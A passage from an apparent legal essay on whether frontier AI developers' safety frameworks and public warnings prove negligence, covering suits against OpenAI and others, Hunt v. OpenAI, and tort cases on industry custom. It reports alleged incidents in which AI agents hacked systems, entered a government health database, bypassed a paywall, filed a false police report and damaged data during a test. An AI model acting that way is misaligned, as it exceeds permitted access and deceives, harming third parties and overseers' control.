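Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies that develop AI. The nonprofits rely even more heavily than Bonta on the developers' own words. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they write that the defendants "tell us" their technology poses catastrophic risks, including AI-driven cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that the defendants "are not wrong".

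The statements claimants quote vary a good deal in value. The oldest are the most dramatic. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, compared AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and wrote that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Both of Altman's remarks predate OpenAI's launch that December. A lawyer could still use these statements, since courts often treat a chief executive's knowledge as the company's. But they are poor evidence of what OpenAI or SpaceX knew about any product, because they concern a technology that neither company had yet built.

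Later statements are closer to the companies' work. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said in a paper that AI as capable as humans could plausibly arrive by 2030 and cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged "safety concerns around AI misuse related to cybersecurity and biorisk". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned of a large-scale biological attack, and in 2025 he put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

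Amodei's figure covers everything that might go wrong with AI, whoever causes it. A jury applying Hand's formula in a negligence case would instead need to know how much one missing precaution at one company raised the chance of one kind of harm. Even a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution might put the chance of disaster at 25% because of what its competitors were doing.

Two days before the nonprofits sued, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover. This may be the claimants' most useful quotation. It is recent, Anthropic wrote it as a company, and false statements in a securities filing can lead to liability, so Anthropic would have little room to dispute the severity of the potential harm (L) later. The statement does not prove that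 Anthropic thought a catastrophe likely, because companies have legal reasons to list even remote risks in such filings.

The nonprofits also list things the models have already done. OpenAI's agents tried to hack a university's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database. Anthropic's model Claude submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. For a future negligence claimant, incidents like these may be more useful than the quotations, because they give a particular developer notice that its own models take harmful actions nobody asked for. They would be much weaker evidence of what Google, Meta or SpaceX knew about their own models.

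While the basic claimants' argument accuses a company of skipping a precaution, the nonprofits mainly argue that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm, that no reliable method of controlling the systems exists, and that the defendants "must be stopped". In a negligence claim, the missing precaution would then be to stop developing frontier models, and its burden (B) would include everything those models might contribute to medicine, science and the economy. Jurors would find that much harder to weigh than the burden of adding a monitor. The nonprofits avoid the calculation by suing only for an injunction under the unfair competition law, but a judge considering so broad an order would probably face a similar question.

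### Florida v. OpenAI

Of the three suits, only Florida's pleads negligence. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally, alleging that ChatGPT harmed its users and people those users attacked. The alleged harms include violence, suicide and addiction. Families have also sued over some of the same events.

In his *Complaint* (2026), Florida Attorney General Uthmeier tries to prove OpenAI's knowledge with a technical report that the company published with GPT-4 in 2023. He quotes OpenAI's warning that unsafe prompts could lead the model to produce undesirable material, "such as giving advice on committing crimes", and alleges that OpenAI has therefore known "for years" that its product advises people on how to commit dangerous acts. Of the three cases, this one makes the clearest use of a model's own safety documentation as proof of notice.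 The quoted warning is specific, concerns a product on sale, and fits Florida's allegation that ChatGPT helped people to plan killings, but it fits the claims about addiction and cognitive decline much less well. Uthmeier also joined two parts of the passage with an ellipsis, and OpenAI would want jurors to read the omitted text.

Other quotations in Florida's complaint are less relevant to its claims. In 2023, Altman gave two reasons to be nervous about AI: it might design new pathogens, and it might hack into computer systems. His statement would be strong evidence after a biological or cyber attack, but Florida alleges neither, so it does little to bring the injuries Florida does allege within the scope of liability. Uthmeier also cites the company's fears of human extinction to argue that ChatGPT's design is defective because its dangers outweigh its benefits. A court may see little connection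 between a future system that could wipe out humanity and the design of a chatbot in 2025.

To show fault, Florida points to the 2024 release of GPT-4o. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before a Google release and evaluated the model in one week when it needed months. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time. OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, later said the process had been "squeezed" and was "not the best way to do it". According to Uthmeier, the Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by highly qualified specialists and outside auditors, and employees were "dismayed" that the company treated the framework as an afterthought.

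If Florida can prove these facts, it will have shown that there was a written precaution and that the chief executive himself decided to cut it short. But Uthmeier took much of the account from press reports, so he will need witnesses or internal records. He would also have to show that GPT-4o counted as a high-risk system under the framework. The tests are also hard to connect to the injuries, because the preparedness team was looking for catastrophic dangers, and more time spent on those would not obviously have revealed that the model flattered vulnerable people. Florida's complaint names five people who used GPT-4o, but neither of the men it links to killings at two Florida universities is among them.

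Uthmeier must also show that OpenAI owed a duty, and he alleges that its duties were "assumed voluntarily, as a condition for the privilege" of selling ChatGPT in Florida. The words "assumed voluntarily" resemble the law of voluntary undertakings, under which a party that takes on a protection it did not owe can acquire a duty to provide it carefully. "A condition for the privilege" sounds more like a duty that comes with doing business in the state. Florida may not need either theory, because the general duty of reasonable care may be enough. Gross negligence requires more than a lack of reasonable care, and for that count Uthmeier alleges a "conscious disregard" for life and safety, citing the warnings of OpenAI's own scientists and Altman's part in the launch, and reserves the right to seek punitive damages.

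Florida's reliance on a published report creates a difficulty for its other claims. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's press release announcing the suit, accuses OpenAI of "concealing serious risks", and the complaint includes a count for failure to warn. OpenAI can answer that it disclosed in 2023 the risk it is accused of hiding. Uthmeier can reasonably reply that few parents or teenagers read technical reports, and that OpenAI told them in its advertising that ChatGPT was safe. Still, a more prominent and specific disclosure is stronger evidence that a developer knew of a risk, and this makes it harder to prove that the developer concealed it. California has less trouble because Bonta accepts that OpenAI warned of the danger and accuses it of misleading people about the safeguards.

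### Where the cases stand

No court has found these allegations to be true. Bonta pleads his facts on "information and belief", the usual phrase for what a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved. In California a defendant normally has 30 days after service to respond, so in early December 2026 the companies' answers were not yet due in either San Francisco case. Florida's suit is six months old, but no ruling on its negligence counts appears to have been published. As in *Garcia*, a ruling that lets those counts proceed would mean only that the allegations, if true, are enough to support the claims.

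The three suits also do not involve the catastrophe that system cards mostly describe, in which someone uses a released model to make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems. A claimant in that case would have to prove what the model added to the attacker's abilities. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a frontier developer negligent based on its system card.

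## The developers' case: a warning is not an admission

A developer can accept that it wrote every sentence the claimants quote and still deny that it was careless. It would argue that describing a class of risk is different from knowing that a particular attack is coming, and that a company that labels a model dangerous out of caution concedes nothing about what the model can do. It would also argue that a company should be free to promise more than the law requires without that promise becoming a legal minimum for that company alone. Finally, it would argue that a careless company would not have run the tests or published the results.

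The points about warnings, labels and publication are mostly about proof, or what a jury may infer from the documents. The point about promises is mainly about policy, or what the law should encourage. If a terrorist or hacker carried out the attack, the developer can also dispute that it owed the victims a duty. OpenAI has made parts of this case in court filings and press statements, and the rest follows from the wording of the documents.

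### General warnings and particular attacks

Every carmaker knows that drunk drivers will kill people with its cars, and could estimate how many, but nobody treats that knowledge as an admission of negligence. A developer would say the same about a system card's warning that a model could help bioterrorists. The warning shows that the company knew a stranger might misuse the model, but not that it knew about the attacker, the target or the gap in its filters that the attacker found.

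OpenAI made a version of this argument in 2025, when it asked a federal court in Hawaii to dismiss a lawsuit over its safety commitments. It said in a filing quoted in MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from the use of a lawful product.

In a negligence case after an attack, claimants would have a good reply on foreseeability, because they need to show only that the general type of harm was predictable. The developer's argument is stronger on punitive damages, where knowledge of a specific weakness matters much more than a general warning. It also helps on duty, because the developer can say that a general warning about criminals does not oblige it to protect everyone from them. Claimants would answer that the developer increased the danger by releasing the model.

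The distinction does not help a company that had information about the actual attacker. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If the province proves that OpenAI's staff knew about that activity, the company will not be able to call its knowledge abstract.

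### Labels chosen out of caution

Developers can argue that a precautionary classification is not a finding that a model is dangerous, just as a hospital that isolates a patient while waiting for a test result has not diagnosed an infection. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology without definitive evidence that the model met the definition, and Anthropic applied protections to Opus 4 before deciding whether the model needed them.

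This argument about proof is strongest on causation. A claimant usually has to show that the model gave the attacker real help, and a label that the company applied because it was unsure cannot prove that.

The argument is weaker on notice. Reasonable care extends to risks that are uncertain, so a company that could not rule out a danger had a reason to guard against it. The hospital in the example could not leave the isolation room open and then argue that it had never confirmed the infection. The argument also does not apply to Astra's cyber abilities, because OpenAI made a finding about them and did not merely take a precaution.

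### Promises above the legal minimum

Under Hand's formula, a developer can break a promise without being negligent. In the earlier example, P × L for the filter was $2 million, so the formula does not require the filter if its total burden is $5 million. A developer might adopt it anyway to reassure customers or regulators, and write it into its safety framework. If the developer later dropped the filter and an attack followed, a court that treated the framework as the standard of care would hold the developer liable for omitting a precaution that the law never required. A rival that had promised nothing would not be liable.

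Developers can argue that such a rule would punish the companies with the most ambitious policies and lead others to write vague ones. They can also point to wording already in the documents. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and OpenAI says some of its practices go beyond legal requirements. Courts have long faced the same question about other companies' internal rules.

Claimants can answer that nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe well enough to do the calculation. The developer's own judgment that a precaution was worth its burden may then be some of the best evidence available. Developers also tend to present their main safeguards as the reason a release is acceptable. OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, so it would struggle to persuade a jury that they were optional.

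### Publication as a sign of care

OpenAI has won a case in which it relied partly on its warnings. A man sued it for defamation in Georgia over false statements that its AI had generated, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. According to Gibson Dunn, OpenAI's law firm, the judge adopted all of the company's arguments. OpenAI argued that it had not even been negligent, because it led the industry in efforts to reduce such errors and took great care to warn users about them. It also argued that the plaintiff had no evidence that it knew of, or recklessly disregarded, the risk that the user in this case would receive false output. The second argument supports the distinction between a general warning and knowledge of a particular harm.

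The comparison with a catastrophe is imperfect, however. A user who has read that a chatbot makes things up can check its answers, but the victims of a pathogen could not have protected themselves by reading a system card. Publishing the card may still help governments and security teams prepare, and it is evidence that the developer investigated the danger thoroughly. But the developer would need other evidence to show that it acted on what it found.

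OpenAI also pointed to its openness in responding to California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri, quoted by Boone, described "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity" since the attack. The effort included detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals.

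In one of its reports, published on August 26, OpenAI said it was creating more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This is a creditable response, but it came after the attack, so it is little evidence of the care OpenAI took before July. The company will need its earlier records to show that.

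Bonta also alleges, according to Xinhua, that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to his investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes his allegation that OpenAI also refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents" it knew of. If Bonta is right, jurors may give the company less credit for what it chose to publish. OpenAI might reply that the two totals use different definitions or cover different dates, or that details of some incidents would help attackers.

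The Hugging Face case also weakens the claim that a careless company would not have tested, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test. A company that chooses to test for a dangerous ability can still be careless about where and how it runs the test.

### Hunt v. OpenAI

The Hawaii case tested more fully what a plaintiff can do with a developer's own words. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate who represented himself, sued OpenAI on May 6, 2025. His claims were public nuisance, defective design, failure to warn, negligent design and violation of the public trust, a doctrine under which Hawaii's government must protect the state's natural resources. He wanted the court to stop OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until the company could show it had comprehensive safety measures.

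Hunt presented his lawsuit as holding OpenAI to its word. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he said he was seeking a pause until the company adopted measures it "has said are needed". He wanted it to restore its commitment to spend 20 percent of its resources on alignment and safety research, and to carry out the safety framework he found in its "Planning for AGI and Beyond". He also objected that OpenAI had removed guardrails against misinformation in April 2025, which his complaint called "a dramatic departure" from its earlier commitments. At least one of his demands, for protocols to protect Hawaii's cultural and natural resources, seems to have been his own idea.

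This material was weaker than what a claimant would have after a catastrophe. "Planning for AGI and Beyond" is a general essay and lacks the capability thresholds and matching safeguards of a safety framework. The 20 percent commitment illustrates the developers' point about promises above the legal minimum, because a judge would have no obvious way to decide that reasonable care required 20 percent rather than 10.

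OpenAI moved to dismiss the case on June 17. It argued that Hunt had not alleged a sufficient injury and that his complaints were policy issues, which the court could not resolve without "subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests". It also invoked the political question doctrine, under which federal courts leave some matters to Congress and the president. Hunt replied that states were free to regulate AI because the Senate had removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a federal bill. OpenAI defended its position in August (MLex, *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments*, 2025).

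In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for OpenAI on September 17, holding that Hunt lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. A plaintiff has standing only if they have suffered, or are about to suffer, a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. The judge quoted many passages from Hunt's complaint, emphasising each "could", "may" and "might", and concluded that the harms were too speculative. The judge also found that Hunt had not shown the harms would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii, and that his expertise in AI safety did not change this. An order against OpenAI would not solve the problem either, because competitors with similar systems could carry on.

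Hunt lost even though, as the judge noted, OpenAI did "not appear to dispute that the use of AI comes with certain risks". The judge also quoted an earlier ruling in *Cousart v. OpenAI*, another suit about AI's risks to humanity, in which a federal court in California reminded the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

The ruling leaves much of the developers' case undecided. The judge declined to consider the political question doctrine and did not reach the merits of the negligence claim. She permanently dismissed only the public trust claim, because that doctrine binds the state, not private companies, and she allowed Hunt to rewrite the others. Hunt filed an amended complaint and again asked for an order against OpenAI. On October 9 the court told the company to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*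 (2025). Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports that the company again argued that possible future harms are not an injury and that an order confined to OpenAI would not cure them. No later ruling appears to have been reported.

### Suing before the harm

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asked lawyers whether, if the risk executives warn about is real, anyone can sue to stop it before disaster strikes. Their answer, in the words of the headline, was "Not So Fast". One reason for their caution, as *Hunt* shows, is that a warning that AI might harm everyone does not identify a particular person who faces imminent harm.

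The four nonprofits suing five AI developers have avoided some of Hunt's difficulties. They sued in a California state court, where the federal standing rules do not apply. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports their claim that they have already had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, so they allege a present harm. Because they are suing several leading developers together, it is harder to object that an order would simply leave AI development to competitors, though other developers would remain. The companies did not immediately comment.

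OpenAI's policy argument is stronger against the nonprofits than it was against Hunt, because he wanted a pause in one state and they want to stop the companies from developing new models altogether.

Both objections are weaker against Bonta because an attack has already happened. Hugging Face says that the agents accessed five customer datasets, so OpenAI cannot dismiss all of the harm as abstract. The objections would also be weaker against people injured in a catastrophe. Their injuries would give them standing, and a court hearing their claims for compensation would be judging one company's past conduct, not setting national policy on AI. *Hunt* is therefore useful to developers mainly before a disaster.

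### The fear of open-ended liability

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that even carefully drafted limits on liability tend to weaken over time, because "the history of liability is one of gradually eroding definitions and conceptual dams". He also observes that lawyers have struggled to define the standard of care for software developers. This makes the developers' fear about their own promises more plausible, since a court that needs a standard might adopt the one the defendant wrote.

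Ball only partly sides with the developers, however. He thinks tort law probably applies to AI already, does not assume that the user is always to blame, and thinks the riskiest course for the industry is to fight to keep the status quo. As one compromise, he suggests that companies or a private standards body set best practices, and that any company that meets them be effectively protected from liability. A company could still depart from those practices and rely on its insurance if something went wrong. Some legislators have proposed similar protections.

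Under that compromise, industry documents would carry more legal weight than they do now, but in the developers' favour. Developers can seek credit for following a framework and no penalty for breaking it without contradiction if the framework is stricter than the law, because a company that meets a higher standard has also met a lower one. But the claimants would dispute that the framework is stricter, and a developer cannot settle the question by calling its policy voluntary.

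Ball also doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes. He argues that the potential losses are so extreme that managers tend to put them out of mind instead of paying for precautions. He suggests that a collective insurance scheme, like the one for nuclear power, might eventually work better. This is an argument for legislators, since a court hearing a negligence claim would have to apply existing law. It also leaves open who should pay in the meantime. Bonta argues in the California Attorney General's complaint that governments, businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

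## The view that frameworks are evidence of reasonable care and no more

In most American courts, following or breaking a safety framework would not by itself settle whether a developer took reasonable care. Judges let jurors hear what an industry usually does and what its written standards recommend, and leave them to decide what reasonable care required.

The cases behind this approach, which involve tugboats, shower doors and forklifts, concern industry custom and voluntary standards, such as those that engineering societies publish. One developer's framework is neither, and a separate line of decisions covers companies that depart from their own rules. But twelve developers now have frameworks, and if these overlap enough, a claimant could argue that they show an industry custom. A developer could use the same overlap to argue that it did what its competitors did.

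### Following custom and departing from it

Under section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a defendant's compliance with custom is evidence of care but "does not preclude a finding of negligence" (reprinted in H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*). Similarly, a departure from custom that increased the risk is evidence of negligence, but the jury may still decide that the defendant was careful enough.

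State courts apply similar rules. Under New Mexico's model jury instruction on NMOneSource, compliance with industry standards or government rules "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive". In *Munzer v Town of Hempstead* (2004), a New York appeals court ordered a new trial partly because the trial judge had restricted the testimony of a consultant on sports and recreational safety. The plaintiff was entitled to present evidence of accepted practice, because a departure from it "may constitute evidence of negligence".

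Suppose every large developer tests its models for biological dangers before releasing them. A company that departed from this custom by skipping the tests might still persuade jurors that its model was too weak to need them. If a company ran the tests but ignored the results, it could lose despite having followed custom.

### The tugs with broken radios

The leading case on custom is another of Judge Learned Hand's shipping decisions, from 15 years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and two of the barges leaked and sank off the New Jersey coast. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) had to decide whether the tugs' owner was partly to blame for not equipping them with radio receivers.

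The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast a forecast every morning and evening. Four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon, partly because of the morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a report like the evening one. Both tugs had radios, but these were the masters' personal property and neither worked.

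The owner could point out that most of the trade did not supply radios either. Hand replied that common practice is usually reasonable but never the measure of reasonableness, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Lawyers still quote these lines against defendants who say everyone else did the same.

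Hand arguably did not need them to decide the case. He found "no custom at all" about receivers, since one company supplied them and the others left that to their crews. So he could hold the owner liable on a narrower ground. When some firms have thought a device necessary, he wrote, a court can at least say that "they were right, and the others too slack".

Claimants could use both parts of the opinion against an AI developer. Under the famous passage, a jury could find that the whole industry is careless. That would answer OpenAI if it argued, in a case over the Hugging Face attack, that its rivals monitored their tests in much the same way. The narrower ground suits a young industry with uneven practices, because the claimant need only show that a few developers took the precaution the defendant left out.

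However, the tug case was easier than most AI cases would be. A suitable receiver was cheap, fairly reliable and plainly useful, and direct evidence showed that a working one would have kept the barges out of the storm. A developer could argue that a competitor's filter or monitoring system is not proven in the same way, and that nobody knows whether it would have stopped the attacker. Hand was also reviewing a judge's decision in an admiralty case, where there is normally no jury. In an ordinary negligence trial, jurors would decide whether the industry had lagged, and different juries might disagree.

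Custom arguably deserves more weight than Hand gave it. If customers understand the risks and can bargain over them, a trade's usual precautions may reflect what those customers think is worth paying for. The barge owner had a towing contract and could have asked for radios. This argument is much weaker for an AI catastrophe, because most victims of a pathogen or of an attack on a hospital network would never have dealt with the developer or known what tests it ran.

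### How a claimant proves a custom

If the parties disagree about what a trade usually does, the claimant has to prove it. Judge Fuchsberg's opinion for New York's highest court in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982) shows how. In 1976 Vincent Trimarco was sliding open his bathtub's glass door when it shattered and cut him severely. The door was ordinary glass, which looked the same as safety glass. A jury put his damages at $400,000 and deducted 40% for his own carelessness, but an intermediate court dismissed the case.

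Trimarco's expert testified that shatterproof materials had been in common use for bathroom enclosures since at least the early 1950s. He also had warnings about plain glass in such places from national safety organisations and federal agencies. His lawyer got the landlords' own managing agent to agree that, since at least 1965, landlords who had to install glass for a shower had customarily used safety glass or plastic.

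The high court held that this was enough for a jury. A custom does not have to be universal, but it must be "fairly well defined" within the trade, so that the defendant either knew of it or was careless not to. Fuchsberg wrote that such evidence is persuasive because it reflects the experience of many people, shows that the precaution is practical, and means that others had a chance to learn the safer way. But customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else", so jurors must still decide whether the custom itself was reasonable.

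A claimant in an AI case could likewise rely on an expert witness, published guidance and the frameworks of the defendant's competitors. As in *Trimarco*, the most damaging evidence might come from the defendant's own staff. Safety researchers follow each other's work closely, and if one of the defendant's researchers testified that every rival used a certain safeguard, the company would find it hard to claim it didn't know about it.

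Fuchsberg also left the jury to decide whether a door that had once been reasonably safe was no longer safe enough by 1976, as safety glass became cheap and common. That change took more than two decades. AI developers revise their safeguards several times a year, so the parties would have to establish which safeguards were usual in the month of the disputed decision.

Trimarco still had to face a second trial on liability because the judge had let jurors see a New York statute that required safety glass in new bathroom enclosures from July 1973. Trimarco's door was older. Although the judge had told jurors that the statute did not cover this door, the high court held that showing it to them had prejudiced the landlords. A claimant's lawyer could make the same mistake with an AI standard, for example by showing jurors a rule about public releases in a case about an internal test.

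### What 107 decisions show

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) reviewed 107 court decisions that discuss standards and concluded that "Compliance is almost never conclusive; noncompliance is rarely sufficient by itself." Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for decisions in which phrases such as "industry standard" or "technical standard" appeared close to "liability", and for design-defect cases that mentioned the main American standards bodies. They then picked out the relevant decisions by hand. Many of these are about physical products such as ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets.

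Hurwitz and Lu base "almost never" and "rarely" on a careful reading of 107 decisions, but they do not count how many came out each way. They warn that the sample is neither comprehensive nor large enough for econometric analysis. It also includes only reported decisions, which leaves out most settlements and many jury verdicts. Still, their conclusion matches § 13, *The T.J. Hooper* and *Trimarco*, so it would be surprising if a larger survey overturned it.

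The article also needs checking because, as Hurwitz and Lu disclose, ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the parts that report the survey and apply it to AI. It worked from their outlines and case summaries, and the draft was then revised by hand. They told ChatGPT that at least one citation was wrong and asked it to find an example, but some errors remain. One footnote quotes Hand as describing custom as a repository of "collective and cumulative learning", a phrase that does not appear in the opinion. Another merges two separate cases, *Estate of Hicks v. Dana* and *Church Insurance v. Trippe*, into one that does not exist. The false quotation is outside the parts that ChatGPT is said to have drafted. The article describes *Trimarco* accurately, but a lawyer should read any other decision it cites before relying on it.

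Hurwitz and Lu's most useful contribution is a list of seven questions that recur when a party introduces a standard in court. The table applies them to safety frameworks.

| Question | Applied to a safety framework |
|---|---|
| What kind of claim is it? | Negligence juries can usually hear about standards, but Pennsylvania bars evidence of compliance in strict-liability claims over a product's design |
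| What is the party using the standard to prove? | A framework may show that a safeguard was practical without showing that reasonable care required it |
| Where does the standard come from? | A legislature, an independent standards body, an industry group or the defendant itself |
| Does it apply to this defendant and this risk? | A threshold for biological weapons says little about a theft from a bank |
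| When did it exist? | A framework written after an attack cannot prove what was usual before it |
| Is the real dispute about an expert witness? | A judge may exclude an expert who mentions a framework but does not apply it to the facts |
| Does it do more than supply evidence? | Some statutes presume that a company which met a standard is not liable, and federal law sometimes displaces state claims |

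The date of a standard matters more for some purposes than for others. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), as Hurwitz and Lu describe it, Mississippi's supreme court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what was widely known in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let a plaintiff use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. Someone suing over the July attack on Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's September call for structured safety documentation to prove what developers customarily did in July. The call might help show that such documentation was practical, but the claimant would need other evidence that it was already practical by then.

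A standard's origin affects how much weight it gets. According to Hurwitz and Lu, one federal court in Georgia trusted standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) partly because of how ISO develops them. A Wisconsin court was more doubtful about a standard after hearing evidence on who sat on the committee. Safety frameworks would get less weight on this basis, since each company writes its own. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group that aims to identify best practices for frontier AI safety, would have the support of more firms, but a claimant could object that developers had too much influence over it.

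Compliance seems to help defendants most in avoiding punitive damages. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts generally refuse to award them against a defendant that complied with standards, because compliance is evidence against conscious disregard. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), for example, a federal judge rejected a claim for punitive damages over a forklift that met industry and workplace-safety standards. A developer that took all the usual precautions might therefore lose a negligence case but avoid punitive damages. That protection would be weaker if its staff had warned that those precautions were failing.

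Hurwitz and Lu expect judges to be especially cautious about AI standards because these have appeared so early. Railway associations developed their standards for couplers and brakes over decades in which accidents showed what went wrong, while AI developers wrote their frameworks to prevent catastrophes that had not happened. This weakens the main reason for trusting custom, which is that it reflects long experience. The point counts against both a developer that relies on having followed the usual practice and a claimant who says that this practice was the least a careful company would do.

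Hurwitz and Lu doubt that AI companies will get the more generous rule that courts have traditionally applied to doctors, partly because AI engineers are not members of a licensed profession that regulates itself. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) explains that, until recently, the Restatements let professionals set their own legal standard through their customary practices. That rule is losing support even for doctors. In 2024 the American Law Institute adopted a standard that custom informs but does not determine, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, although each state can decide whether to follow it.

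Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the law more favourably to claimants, writing that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards and best practices as "strongly probative of negligence". This is compatible with the survey, since strong evidence can still be insufficient on its own. But their claim is most persuasive for standards that an industry widely follows, and AI developers may not have many of those.

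### Do AI developers share a custom?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) provides the best evidence on this. It scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and that of Cohere, a smaller developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

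They also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The table breaks this down by area.

| Area | Best of the twelve on every criterion | Median company | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treatment: what safeguards the company will use | 54% | 21% | 33 |
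| Identification: how it looks for risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysis: how much risk it accepts and how it measures it | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The low scores do not themselves show that developers lack a custom. Stelling and colleagues measured the frameworks against an ideal drawn from much older industries, and twelve companies could all score 18% by doing the same few things. But many of the best practices appear in only one or a few companies' frameworks. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk, and the median score on that criterion was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit, so a claimant could not plausibly call either practice a custom.

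The companies do share a basic method, which they apply mainly to familiar dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report* found that multiple companies acted on it in 2025 by adding biological safeguards as a precaution. The strongest candidate for a custom is therefore testing a very capable model for biological and cyber dangers, comparing the results with a threshold set beforehand, and strengthening protections if the model may have reached it. A leading developer that released such a model without any tests of this kind would need a good explanation for omitting them.

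Beyond that, the agreement is too vague to be of much use in court. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps such as pausing development. Under *Trimarco* a custom must be fairly well defined, and jurors could not easily tell whether a company had departed from a practice of pausing when it thought fit.

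The study is also limited as evidence of custom, which depends on what companies do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's conduct may differ from what it writes, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A developer's safeguards may be much better or worse than its framework suggests. System cards are better evidence of what companies have done, and internal records and sworn testimony would be better still. The scores are also dated, because Anthropic has since replaced its top-scoring policy with a softer one and OpenAI is rewriting its own.

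Uneven practice among developers may help claimants more than it hurts them. In *The T.J. Hooper* only one company supplied radios, and that was enough for Hand to call the rest too slack. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that one company's commitment to a measure is evidence against the claim that the measure is impractical. The comparison is imperfect because the radios were already installed and working, while a commitment on paper may describe something that nobody has yet built. But if one developer can show that it blocks a certain kind of request without driving away its customers, its competitors will struggle to argue that the burden was too great.

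A claimant would be mistaken to offer the 54% as the standard of care, because no company has reached it and many of the criteria have little connection with any particular injury. A negligence claim also depends on a precaution the company failed to take, which a claimant cannot identify from a low overall score.

Jurors have another reason to be wary of the industry's own practices, because several of the twelve companies measure their models' risk relative to what competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards fall across the industry, with each company citing the others to justify its own conduct. Hand's rule would still allow a jury to hold every company involved responsible, because it does not treat custom as conclusive.

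### Whether voluntary standards already have legal force

Written standards could supply some of the detail that the frameworks lack. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024. ISO publishes an AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to which companies can be certified. These documents mostly describe how a company should organise its work, for example by testing its systems and recording its decisions, and do not specify how often a filter must catch a request for help with a pathogen.

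New federal guidance may not fill that gap soon. The Trump administration revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety in January 2025. Its 2025 AI Action Plan still gives NIST a leading role in developing standards, but Hurwitz and Lu quote it as calling for work on particular sectors such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. Standards for those sectors would matter little in a suit over a model that helped a terrorist.

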